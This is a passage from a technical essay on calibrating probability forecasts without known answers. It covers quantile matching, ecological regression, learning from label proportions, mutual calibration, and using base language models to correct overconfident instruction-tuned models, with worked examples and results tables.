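Suppose the source is calibrated and gives 90% and 10% equally often, so V is 0.16. The AI also rates half the claims likely and half unlikely, but it is right only 70% of the time. After matching, it gives 90% to the likely half and 10% to the unlikely half. Its Brier score is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always giving 50%. C is 0.08, half of V. Calibrated forecasts of 70% and 30% would have scored 0.21.

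The AI's ranking contained useful information, but matching cancelled all of its benefit. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time, the matched forecasts would have scored 0.33.

An AI that ranks claims better than the source would be underconfident, but in this example that would worsen its score only slightly. If it put 95% of claims on the right side, the matched forecasts would score 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for calibrated ones.

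The coin game can produce an even more misleading match. Satopää and colleagues imagine a forecaster who is told the results of two tosses without realising that only one of them counts. This forecaster says 100% after hearing "two heads" and 0% otherwise. An all-knowing forecaster would also say 100% a quarter of the time and 0% the rest, so quantile matching would leave the misinformed forecaster's answers unchanged. But those answers are wrong a quarter of the time. They have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the correct answers of only 0.0625. Their Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by always saying 25%.

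Satopää and colleagues define noise as variability in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and real forecasters have plenty of it. They analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community and found that training, teamwork and tracking talented forecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. A wide spread in a forecaster's confidences may therefore come from noise as well as knowledge.

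### Whether AI ranks questions as well as people do

The answer depends on the AI system and on the people. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and kept the latest 1,614 for testing. They measured discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The human crowd reached 0.958, while language models' forecasts reached only about 0.66 to 0.68 after Platt scaling. Quantile matching, like Platt scaling, leaves the AUC unchanged (apart from ties), so giving those models the crowd's confidence distribution would have made them look far better informed than they were.

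Timing may explain some of that gap. The human data from Polymarket include prices from the whole period until a market closed, and the later prices reflect news that came out during that period.

The best AI systems now do much better. In summer 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

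Equal Brier scores on the same questions would be strong evidence for the premise about ranking. A calibrated source has no calibration error, so an AI with the same score must have at least as much resolution. But the Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also object that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI benefits more from access to data than from judgment. That advantage may not extend to open research questions.

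Metaculus avoids the first of these problems by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in that summer's tournament, a difference that chance could easily explain. The top ten bots of late 2024 had lost by 8.9 points. However, a team of all 274 bots in the summer 2026 tournament lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. An analyst could perhaps justify borrowing the professionals' confidence distribution for one of the best bots, but would have had little basis for using it for a typical entrant.

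These scores also depend on calibration, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking.

### Seasonal rainfall forecasts

Meteorologists have run into the limits of quantile matching. Weather services produce seasonal outlooks by simulating the same season many times with global climate models. The spread within this ensemble of simulations is supposed to show how uncertain the forecast is. The raw rainfall figures are often biased, and quantile mapping corrects them by replacing, for example, the model's 80th-percentile rainfall with the 80th percentile of the rainfall observed at that place.

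The method was rapidly becoming the usual choice at forecasting agencies when Zhao, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *How suitable is quantile mapping for postprocessing GCM precipitation forecasts?*, tested it on rainfall forecasts from POAMA, an Australian seasonal model. They asked whether it met three aims:

- It should remove bias.
- It should give the ensemble a reliable spread, so that the forecasts express the right amount of uncertainty.
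- It should make the forecasts at least as skilful as simply using the historical climate. They call this property coherence.

Quantile mapping was highly effective at removing bias, but it did not ensure a reliable spread or coherence, even where the raw forecasts had a significant positive correlation with the observed rainfall. Where they had no such correlation, the mapped forecasts tended to do worse than forecasts based on the historical climate.

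According to Zhao and colleagues, both failures occur because quantile mapping ignores the correlation between forecasts and observations. It compares the two distributions without accounting for whether the model predicted wet seasons in the years that turned out wet.

A simplified calculation shows how a positive correlation can fall short. Measure rainfall on a scale where the historical average is 0 and the variance is 1, and suppose a single mapped forecast has that same average and variance. If its correlation with actual rainfall is r, its mean squared error is

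1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r.

Always predicting the historical average has an error of 1, so the mapped forecast is worse whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.3 its error is 1.4. Multiplying the forecast by r would reduce the error to 1 − r², or 0.91, which is slightly better than the historical average. (The break-even point for a whole ensemble is different, because averaging the simulations narrows their spread.)

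Matching an AI to a calibrated but uncertain human source may do less damage than the rainfall mapping does. The mapping gives each simulation the spread of the rainfall itself, as though the model could predict every wet and dry season, whereas the human source provides a less extreme target.

The meteorologists are better off in another respect, because they have years of past forecasts paired with observations. Zhao and colleagues used these pairs in an alternative method, Bayesian joint probability modelling, which estimates how forecasts and observations vary together. This method met all three aims. Nobody can fit such a model to an AI's confidences without known answers to pair them with.

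### The missing fact

One additional number would prevent the worst outcome, which is doing worse than the base rate. That number is the covariance C between the matched forecasts and the answers. If the average is right, the analyst can then pull the matched forecasts towards the base rate:

new forecast = base rate + (C / V) × (matched forecast − base rate).

In the example with 90% and 10%, C/V is one half, so the forecasts become 70% and 30%. The expected Brier score falls to Var(Y) − C²/V, which is never worse than the base rate's score. This is the best straight-line correction, and it restores calibration completely when there are only two levels of confidence. If there are more, it may leave errors at individual levels.

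The covariance could be estimated from a random sample of the new questions, if somebody can answer them. In the example, 84 answers would be enough to estimate the 70% with a standard error of five percentage points. A question-by-question comparison with a reference model, as in Kong and colleagues' method, can also supply information about the pairing that the two separate distributions lack.

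Quantile matching is harmless when people use only the ranking. A funder who wants the ten most promising claims out of a hundred will choose the same ten with or without it. It is also harmless when people want to control how many cases get attention. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a system that screens blockchain addresses for financial crime and flags, for instance, those with the top 0.1% of scores. This sets the investigators' workload, but the paper stresses that it does not reveal what share of the flagged addresses are innocent. If many scores are tied, the number of flagged addresses can also be far from the target. On one blockchain, a threshold meant to flag about 13,000 addresses flagged only 281.

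Quantiles can support a stronger claim if some answers are known. Companies that detect malicious activity retrain their models regularly, which changes the scores and disrupts the thresholds customers have set. The method in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses cases known to be benign to remap each new model's scores, so that a given score corresponds to the same false-positive rate as before. A customer who blocks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and raises an alert at 1% can keep the same thresholds after an update. The mapping needs no malicious examples because the false-positive rate depends only on benign cases, but the mapping would have to change if the benign cases changed. The remapped score also isn't the probability that a case is malicious, which would depend on how common attacks are and how well the model detects them.

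## Recovering a calibration curve from many group totals

Totals for many groups can show how forecasts pair up with answers, which a single total for the whole population can't. If the groups with more high-confidence claims also have more true claims, the size of the difference is evidence about how often high-confidence claims are true.

### Two groups and two equations

Suppose an AI system gives every claim a probability of either 90% or 10%. In group A, 80% of the claims get the high forecast and 62% of all the claims are true. In group B, 30% get the high forecast and 37% are true. Let h be the share of high-confidence claims that are true and l the share of low-confidence claims that are true. If both rates are the same in the two groups, then

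0.8h + 0.2l = 0.62
0.3h + 0.7l = 0.37.

The only solution is h = 0.72 and l = 0.22. These are the confidences the system should have reported, so it was overconfident at both levels. A single base rate can determine either the constant or the multiplier in Platt scaling, but these two totals determine both, giving a multiplier of about 0.50 and a constant of about −0.16.

A forecaster who uses ten levels of confidence needs at least ten groups, and the mix of forecasts has to differ between them. If group B had the same mix as group A, the second equation would only repeat the first. If the mixes differ only slightly, small errors in the totals cause large errors in the estimates. In the example, an error of two percentage points in group A's total changes h by 2.8 points. If 70% of group B's claims had the high forecast, the same error would change h by 6 points.

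With more groups than levels, usually no set of rates fits every total exactly, so the analyst looks for the best fit. The standard method is to fit a linear regression of each group's share of true claims on its share of forecasts at each level, with no intercept. Each coefficient estimates the share of claims at that level that are true. Statisticians call this ecological regression, or Goodman regression, after a 1953 paper by Leo Goodman. Political scientists use it to estimate how different racial groups voted when they know only each precinct's racial make-up and vote count.

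### The ecological fallacy

The calculation assumes that claims at a given confidence level are true equally often in both groups. Suppose instead that group A comes from a field where most claims are true and group B from a field where most are false. The system gives more high forecasts in the first field but can't tell true claims from false ones within either field. Then, at both confidence levels, 62% of the claims in group A and 37% of those in group B are true.

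These rates produce the same totals as before, so the two equations still give 72% and 22%. If the groups are equally large, the real rates across both are about 55% and 43%. Forecasts of 72% and 22% would get a Brier score of 0.28, which is better than the original forecasts' 0.36 but worse than the 0.25 from stating the base rate for every claim.

The ecological fallacy, known since a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, is drawing a false conclusion about individuals from a pattern among groups. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate it with the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 US presidential campaign. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in the counties with the most Black residents, although only 0.3% of Black voters surveyed in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters supported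 him more strongly in counties where more Black people lived. In neighbouring South Carolina, the county pattern was reversed.

Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested the methods on data where they knew the individual answers. North Carolina publishes each registered voter's race and party, so they could hide the individual records, keep the totals for 2,465 precincts, and compare the estimates with the truth. 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. A widely used method that the political scientist Gary King introduced in 1997 put the gap at 72 points. All four methods they tried overestimated the gap, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere.

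An AI forecaster could cause the same kind of error. If its confident claims are true more often in fields where it is confident about a larger share of claims, regression on field totals will exaggerate how well the forecaster separates true claims from false ones.

One remedy is to control for other features of the groups, such as the field's typical sample size. The true rates then need to be unrelated to the mix of forecasts only among groups with similar features. In North Carolina, controlling for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university cut the error in the estimated gap by about six points, but the gap was still roughly 12 points too wide. Controls also remove some of the variation that the method needs. The share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 might explain much of the Wallace pattern, but it tracks the county's Black population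 so closely that controlling for it would leave little variation to compare.

Nobody can confirm from the totals alone that the controls are sufficient. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) therefore recommends routinely calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Using this test, Kuriwaki and McCartan remained confident that party registration in North Carolina was racially polarised, although their estimate of the gap was too high. Similarly, an analyst of forecasts might be able to establish that a system is overconfident, but not by how much.

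Impossible results are another warning. In part of a Wisconsin congressional district, the regression implied that 102% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters also voted for the Republican House candidate. It estimated that 9% of Joe Biden's voters did, but anonymous ballot records showed 16%.

### Limits that hold without the assumption

Arithmetic alone rules out some calibration curves. If group A has 100 claims, of which 80 have the high forecast of 90% and 62 are true, then at most 20 of the true claims can have the low forecast. Between 42 and 62 of them must therefore have the high forecast. The true rate for high forecasts in group A is between 52.5% and 77.5%, so 90% was too high whichever claims were true.

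Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method of bounds in 1953. The ranges are often wide. If group B also has 100 claims, the true rate for all 110 high forecasts could be anywhere from 38% to 84%. This range still rules out 90%, but we can't tell from it whether to replace 90% with 40% or 80%.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) shows how much an analyst can learn from knowing only the direction of a relationship. In the example, if we assume that high-confidence claims within each group are true at least as often as low-confidence ones, the range shrinks to between 55% and 84%. At the lower end, the system can tell which fields have a higher share of true claims, but not which claims within a field are more likely to be true.

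*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) combines the bounds with regression and discards datasets where the two contradict each other. It tested this on hundreds of datasets with known answers. In most of the remaining datasets, the combined range contained the truth, and it was much narrower on average than the bounds alone.

### Groups formed at random

The ecological fallacy arises because groups differ in ways that affect the answers. Someone who controls the grouping can prevent this by assigning claims to groups at random. The groups then differ only by chance, and with enough groups, those differences are informative about the calibration curve.

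Machine learning researchers study this case as part of learning from label proportions. They know the features of every item but only the share of positive answers in each group, which they call a bag. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, give a simple way of estimating a model's score from such data. Let k be the number of claims in each group, p the overall share of true claims and a the share in one particular group. For each claim in that group, the method calculates the penalty the forecast would get if the claim were true and the penalty if it were false. It multiplies the first by

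w = k(a − p) + p

and the second by 1 − w, then adds the results.

With k = 10, p = 0.4 and a = 0.6, the weights are 2.4 and −1.4. A forecast of 70% has a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so the estimate is

2.4 × 0.09 − 1.4 × 0.49 = −0.47.

A real Brier score can't be negative, so this estimate isn't useful by itself. If only two of the ten claims were true, the weights would be −1.6 and 2.6, and the estimate for the same forecast would be 1.13. The errors cancel only when we average over many groups.

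To see why they cancel, take one claim whose answer is y (1 if true, 0 if false). The other k − 1 claims in its group are a random selection, so on average (k − 1)p of them are true. The expected number of true claims in the group, ka, is therefore y + (k − 1)p, and the expected value of w is

y + (k − 1)p − kp + p = y.

The weight w is thus a very noisy substitute for the missing answer y, but right on average. Every score for a yes-or-no question equals y times the penalty for a true claim plus (1 − y) times the penalty for a false one, so replacing y with w gives an unbiased estimate of any such score, including the Brier and log scores. The analyst also needs p, which is easy to estimate by averaging the group totals.

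The same substitution produces a calibration curve. Averaging w over all the claims that a system rated at 90% gives an estimate of the share that are true. An analyst can also fit Platt scaling by minimising the estimated log score. As the number of groups grows, the fitted curve approaches the one that individual answers would have given, because the log score is proper.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the estimates while training a neural network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using random groups of 32. The estimated penalty closely followed the real one throughout training but was noisier.

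### The cost of group size

Each group, however large, supplies only one number about the answers, its total. If the number of claims is fixed, groups of 100 supply a tenth as many totals as groups of ten.

Suppose a system gives high confidence to half of its claims, and 70% of those are true, while 10% of the rest are true. We want to estimate the 70% with a standard error of five percentage points. If we know whether each claim is true, we need 84 high-confidence claims, or about 170 claims in total. Goodman regression on random groups would need about 70 groups of ten (700 claims) or about 60 groups of 100 (6,000 claims). The number of groups hardly changes, so the number of claims needed grows almost in proportion to group size.

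The method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues is less efficient because all the claims in a group share the same weight, so any error in that weight doesn't average out within the group. They say the method needs roughly k times as much data as learning from individual answers, but their bound implies k² times as much. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026) interpret the bound the same way in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, and they reduce the data needed to k times as much.

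Their improvement is easiest to see with the Brier score, where population totals leave only the covariance between forecasts and answers unknown. Applebaum and colleagues estimate everything else from the whole dataset and use the individual groups only for the covariance. For each group, this means multiplying

(a − p) × (sum of the group's forecasts − usual sum for a group of that size).

If 60% of a group's claims are true instead of the usual 40%, and its forecasts add up to 5.0 instead of the usual 4.4, the product of the two differences is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Averaging this product over many random groups gives the covariance. The noise per group has a bound that doesn't depend on the group size k. The same approach works for the log score and other penalties.

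*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) had already used a similar idea for the Brier score. It also proves that on some problems every method needs about k times as much data.

Applebaum and colleagues trained neural networks on group totals from image, particle physics, census and advertising click data, then measured the log score on individual cases. They compared their new estimator with the earlier one and with proportion matching, which adjusts a model until its average forecast in each group matches the group's total. Proportion matching did best with small groups. With larger groups, the new estimator did better on every task except the easy one of telling odd digits from even ones. With groups of 2,048 members, no method learned anything useful from the image, physics or census data, but the new estimator still did best on the advertising data.

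The unbiased estimators do much worse on a harder task. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used random groups to train networks to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. The table shows the percentage of test photographs each method classified correctly.

| Method | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 128 |
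|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching (Ma and colleagues) | 94.0 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Proportion matching | 93.5 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| Estimator of Applebaum and colleagues | 45.4 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| Estimator of Busa-Fekete and colleagues | 33.0 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 26.4 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the two estimators' poor results to negative penalties. With weights of 2.4 and −1.4, a network can lower the estimated log score without limit by pushing the claim's forecast towards 100%, whether or not the claim is true. A large network can do this for each training example separately. Platt scaling adjusts only two numbers, which move all the forecasts together, so I expect this to be much less of a problem there. The experiments also measured accuracy, not calibration.

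Non-random groups are a more serious problem for recalibration. When Ma and colleagues put similar photographs in the same group, both estimators fell to about 11% accuracy, barely above guessing. The formula for w multiplies any unusual total by k, as if it had arisen by chance. If groups A and B from the earlier example each have 100 claims, the weights are about 13 and −12, and the estimated true rate for high-confidence claims is 618%.

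Moment matching doesn't require random groups, but it assumes that the answers are independent once each item's features are known. It matches each group's total and other statistics, such as the share of pairs in which both items belong to a given category. On blood cells grouped mostly by patient, it reached 94% accuracy, compared with 77% for proportion matching.

### Correct totals with wrong individual forecasts

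A model fitted by proportion matching, which seems the most natural method, can match the totals perfectly and still be wrong about individual claims. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) gives the extreme case. If exactly half the claims in every group are true, a model that calls every true claim false and every false claim true gets all the totals right, no matter how many such groups are added.

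Fitting a model to group totals is safer when the groups are lopsided. Yu and colleagues prove that if at least 90% of the claims in each group have the same answer, a model that matches the totals must classify at least 80% of the claims correctly. At 70%, the guarantee falls to 40%.

Yu and colleagues found that groups with different kinds of members also help. They predicted which of 32,561 Americans in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000, comparing a model trained on group totals with a baseline that predicted the majority answer in each person's group.

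| People grouped by | Number of groups | Error of the model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Family relationship | 5 | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Race | 5 | 24.0% | 24.3% |

Five groups were enough when people were grouped by family relationship, but five racial groups were almost useless. Yu and colleagues explain that the racial groups had very similar mixes of features, so most of the totals were redundant. An analyst should therefore check how much the mix of forecasts varies between groups before trusting a calibration curve recovered from their totals.

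One shortcut is to treat each group's average as the answer for every claim in it. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with squared errors, this is the same as matching the group averages while adding a penalty for differences between forecasts in the same group. The penalty reduces noise but biases the forecasts towards one another. In a random group, where some claims deserve 90% and others 10%, it would make a good forecaster underconfident. Javanmard and colleagues propose applying only part of the penalty.

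### Where group totals could come from

Advertising companies have the strongest commercial reason to use these methods. They want to predict whether a person who clicks on an advertisement will buy something, but the click and the purchase happen on different websites. Applebaum and colleagues explain that privacy rules in browsers such as Safari and Firefox have stopped companies from linking the two, and the browsers report purchases only in aggregate. An advertiser might learn that 10% of the people who saw an advertisement installed an app, but not which people. A group can be an entire advertising campaign, so methods that work with large groups are valuable.

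Precinct vote counts are another source of group totals, but neighbours tend to vote alike, so precincts are far from random groups. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* notes that few theoretical results yet show when precinct totals and data about individual voters are enough for sound estimates.

An audit of AI answers could avoid the ecological fallacy because the auditor chooses the groups. A company might let an auditor grade confidential answers and publish only the number correct in each batch. If the auditor assigns answers to batches at random, anyone who knows the system's stated confidence in each answer and which answers are in each batch could estimate the system's calibration curve. Grouping the answers by customer or subject would bring back the fallacy.

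Forecasting platforms and research bodies could do the same with confidential outcomes. They would have to publish which questions belong to each group, how many resolved as true, what counted as true and how they formed the groups. Totals by discipline, which replication projects already publish, are a poor substitute because disciplines are few and differ in many ways.

Small groups give better estimates but less privacy. If 40% of claims are true, about 1 in 165 random groups of ten has no true claims, so its total reveals all ten answers. Publishing totals for overlapping groups is also risky, because two groups that differ by a single claim can reveal that claim's answer. A publisher can protect the answers by adding random noise to the totals. Javanmard and colleagues found that noisy group totals sometimes produce a better model than noisy individual answers with the same level of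 privacy.

For most open research questions, nobody has the answers needed to compute group totals. The SCORE programme replicated claims from 164 papers, enough for only 16 groups of ten. An organisation with so few results would do better to publish them individually. Group totals are useful when the answers exist but must stay private, or when somebody can count the true cases without identifying them.

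## Using a calibrated model to correct a stronger one

A calibrated model can be used to estimate how many claims in a group are true when nobody has counted them. If it gives 50 claims a probability of 60%, about 30 of them are true, and the same calculation gives a total for the claims it puts at 40%. An analyst can compare a second model's forecasts with these totals without learning whether any particular claim is true. Kong and colleagues worked out how far this comparison can correct the second model when it is more accurate than the first but worse calibrated.

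### Mutual calibration

Suppose two models rate the same 100 claims. The stronger model gives every claim either 90% or 10%, and the reference model gives every claim either 60% or 40%.

| | Reference: 60% | Reference: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model: 90% | 40 claims | 10 claims |
| Stronger model: 10% | 10 claims | 40 claims |

Both models' forecasts average 50%, so comparing them with a base rate of 50% would not show an error. But if the reference model is calibrated, 30 claims in the 60% column and 20 in the 40% column are true. For the stronger model to be calibrated too, 45 of its 50 forecasts of 90% would have to come true. At most 30 of these can be in the 60% column, because only 30 claims there are true, and at most 10 can be in the 40% column, because it contains only 10 of the 90% forecasts. At most 40 of the 50 can therefore come true, which is 80%, so the 90% forecasts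 are at least ten points too high, whichever claims are true.

Two models are mutually calibrated if some assignment of true and false to the questions would make both of them calibrated at once. No such assignment exists here. If the two models' forecasts were unrelated, with 25 claims in each cell, the limit would be 25 + 20 = 45, exactly the number required for the stronger model to be calibrated. The models would then be mutually calibrated, and the reference would give no reason to doubt the 90%. This would show only that their forecasts are compatible, not that either model is calibrated.

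When mutual calibration fails, a bookmaker can make money whatever happens. Suppose one trader believes the stronger model and another believes the reference, and the bookmaker deals with both in contracts that pay $1 if a claim is true:

- With the trader who believes the stronger model, the bookmaker sells a contract on each 90% claim for 90 cents and buys one on each 10% claim for 10 cents.
- With the trader who believes the reference, the bookmaker buys a contract on each 60% claim for 60 cents and sells one on each 40% claim for 40 cents.

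Both traders consider these prices fair. On the 80 claims where the models lean the same way, the bookmaker buys one contract and sells another, so the payouts cancel and leave a profit of 30 cents. On the other 20 claims, the bookmaker either buys two contracts or sells two, and can lose at most 70 cents. The total profit is therefore at least

80 × $0.30 − 20 × $0.70 = $10.

Economists have studied this condition since Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published their no-trade theorem in 1982. People who start from the same beliefs and revise them rationally can't be exploited in this way. Kong and colleagues also show that if at most $1 changes hands in each trade, the largest guaranteed profit per claim is between one and two times the smallest combined calibration error the two models could have.

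### The smallest correction that removes the contradiction

The bookmaker's profit proves that at least one model is miscalibrated, but not which one. Kong and colleagues assume that the reference is right and correct the stronger model in four steps:

1. Collect both models' forecasts on the same unanswered questions and count how often each pair of forecasts occurs.
2. Find every set of corrected forecasts for the stronger model that could be calibrated if the reference is.
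3. Choose the set closest to the stronger model's original forecasts.
4. Use it to relabel the stronger model's forecasts on new questions, without running the reference again.

In the example, between 40% and 80% of the high forecasts can come true. Half of all the claims are true, so the shares of high and low forecasts that come true must add up to 100%. The corrections compatible with the reference therefore range from 40% for the high forecasts and 60% for the low ones to 80% and 20%. Of these, 80% and 20% is closest to the original 90% and 10%.

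This correction is called a projection because it moves the forecasts to the nearest point of a set. It improves the Brier score under every assignment of answers that keeps the reference calibrated. If 80% of the high forecasts come true, the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. If only 60% do, it falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

The reason is geometric. Treat the stronger model's forecasts as a point q, with one coordinate for each level of confidence, and let t be the true shares at those levels. Measure squared distance by the average squared difference over all the questions. If the reference is calibrated, t lies somewhere in the set of compatible corrections. That set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two compatible corrections is also compatible. If h is the point of the set closest to q, the lines from h to q and from h to t must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, a small step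 from h towards t would bring it closer to q. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|q − t|² ≥ |q − h|² + |h − t|².

The left side is the calibration error before the correction, and |h − t|² is the error afterwards. The Brier score therefore improves by at least |q − h|², which anyone can compute without knowing the answers. In this example, that lower bound is 0.1² = 0.01.

No other correction can guarantee a larger gain, because the true shares might be exactly h. If the two models are mutually calibrated, no correction can guarantee a gain, because some possible assignment of answers would make the stronger model calibrated already, and any change to its forecasts would then worsen its score. A guaranteed gain is therefore possible exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. Kong and colleagues prove this for a broad class of proper scores by replacing squared distance with the divergence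 that corresponds to each score.

A reference that gives every question the same probability supplies only a base rate, so any correction whose average matches that rate is compatible with it. The closest such correction under the Brier score is the simple addition described earlier, with its guaranteed gain of c², and under the log score it is the logit shift. A reference with several levels of confidence also gives information about the spread of the forecasts.

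The projection corrects the forecasts only as much as needed to remove the contradiction. If 60% of the high forecasts come true, the corrected forecasts of 80% and 20% are still 20 points off. The method is therefore likely to leave some overconfidence when the reference is vague or its forecasts are only loosely related to the stronger model's.

### Base models as references

A language model's base model is an obvious candidate for the reference. Developers first train the base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The later training usually makes the model more accurate but also overconfident. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked this change across three published stages of Olmo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.163 after training on example responses to 0.196 after training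 on preferences between responses, and to 0.212 after final reinforcement learning.

Kong and colleagues used base models to correct the instruction-tuned versions of three models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. The instruction-tuned models reasoned in writing before choosing an option, while the base models chose immediately. Each model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. They worked out the correction from 1,531 other questions, without using the correct answers.

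The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux. Temperature scaling, in the last column, used the answers to the 1,531 questions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After projection | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

For Qwen and Ministral, the projection gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling did with more than a thousand answers. For LLaMA, it removed only about half of the error. Kong and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's base model giving unusually many low confidences, which carried less information. A vague reference allows a wide range of corrections, so the nearest one may be close to the original forecasts.

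To check whether the base models' forecasts mattered, the researchers also shuffled the options and tried a reference that gave each one the same probability. This reference is calibrated but uninformative, and it reduced the ECE only to 0.115 for Qwen, 0.245 for LLaMA and 0.150 for Ministral. Most of the improvement with the base models therefore came from their forecasts, not from a general reduction in confidence.

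The projection can change which option a model chooses, and Ministral's accuracy rose from 80.30% to 80.48%. The uninformative reference also raised it to 80.48%, so the base model's knowledge probably had little to do with the gain, although Kong and colleagues suggest that the base model may correct some confident mistakes.

Simply averaging the two models' confidences in each question did better than the projection on the Brier score.

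| Model | Projection | Average of the two confidences | Temperature scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.212 | 0.176 | 0.187 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.148 |

Averaging probably performs best because it uses the base model's forecast for each new question, which can improve discrimination. The projection and temperature scaling only remap the stronger model's own forecasts. However, averaging requires running the base model on every new question and has no guarantee.

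The projection also depends on how finely confidences are rounded, which is hard to choose without answers. Kong and colleagues rounded them to the nearest percentage point before counting the pairs. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 points would have cut LLaMA's ECE from 0.134 to 0.051 but raised Qwen's from 0.035 to 0.099. At that precision, many of the reference's confidence levels contain only one question. The method then treats the reference's probability for that question as exact and comes close to copying the reference, which would make a more accurate model underconfident. The researchers recommend the finest rounding that still leaves enough questions for each pair of forecasts, which has to be judged but doesn't require answers.

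Computation grows with the number of different reports a model can make, so the method suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones. Yes-or-no forecasts are easier still, since each report is a single probability.

### Matching the base model more closely

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a base model to calibrate a stronger one, without seeking a guarantee. Luo, Wang and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the stronger model's confidences as close as possible to the base model's. They call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment because it uses only the questions on which both models choose the same option.

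When the models disagree, the base model gives the stronger model's choice a low probability, even though that choice is often right. Luo and colleagues found that including these questions makes the temperature too large, which would leave the stronger model underconfident. The method therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the models agree, which are probably easier than average. It then applies this temperature to all questions, assuming that the stronger model is overconfident to the same degree on all of them.

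Luo and colleagues report that the method improved average ECE by up to 15.08% on common benchmarks. They also applied it to GPT-4o, whose base version isn't public, by using other pre-trained models as references.

In the comparison by Kong and colleagues, this method gave LLaMA an ECE of 0.045 on MMLU-Redux, much better than the projection's 0.134. It did worse than the projection for Qwen (0.099 against 0.035) and Ministral (0.091 against 0.022). The LLaMA result makes sense because this method picks the temperature that brings the stronger model closest to the reference, while the projection adjusts the model only enough to remove the contradiction.

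The method can also fail. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it left Ministral's ECE almost unchanged (0.169 before and 0.167 after) and raised its Brier score from 0.205 to 0.210. The projection reduced the ECE to 0.057 and the Brier score to 0.178.

Luo and colleagues' method is for multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues wanted one for questions that a model answers in its own words. Their simplest version, BaseCal-ReEval, has three steps:

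1. The instruction-tuned model writes a response.
2. The base model reads the question and the response, and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word).
3. The average of those probabilities becomes the confidence in the response.

This means running a second model on every response. BaseCal-Proj, a version that needs less compute, approximates the base model's final-layer activations instead. Researchers record both models' final-layer activations on the same text and fit a linear map from the instruction-tuned model's activations to the base model's. When the system is used, the map converts the instruction-tuned model's activations, and the base model's output layer turns the result into probabilities.

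The table gives the ECE for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. The first four datasets require free-form answers, and MMLU is multiple-choice.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
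| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
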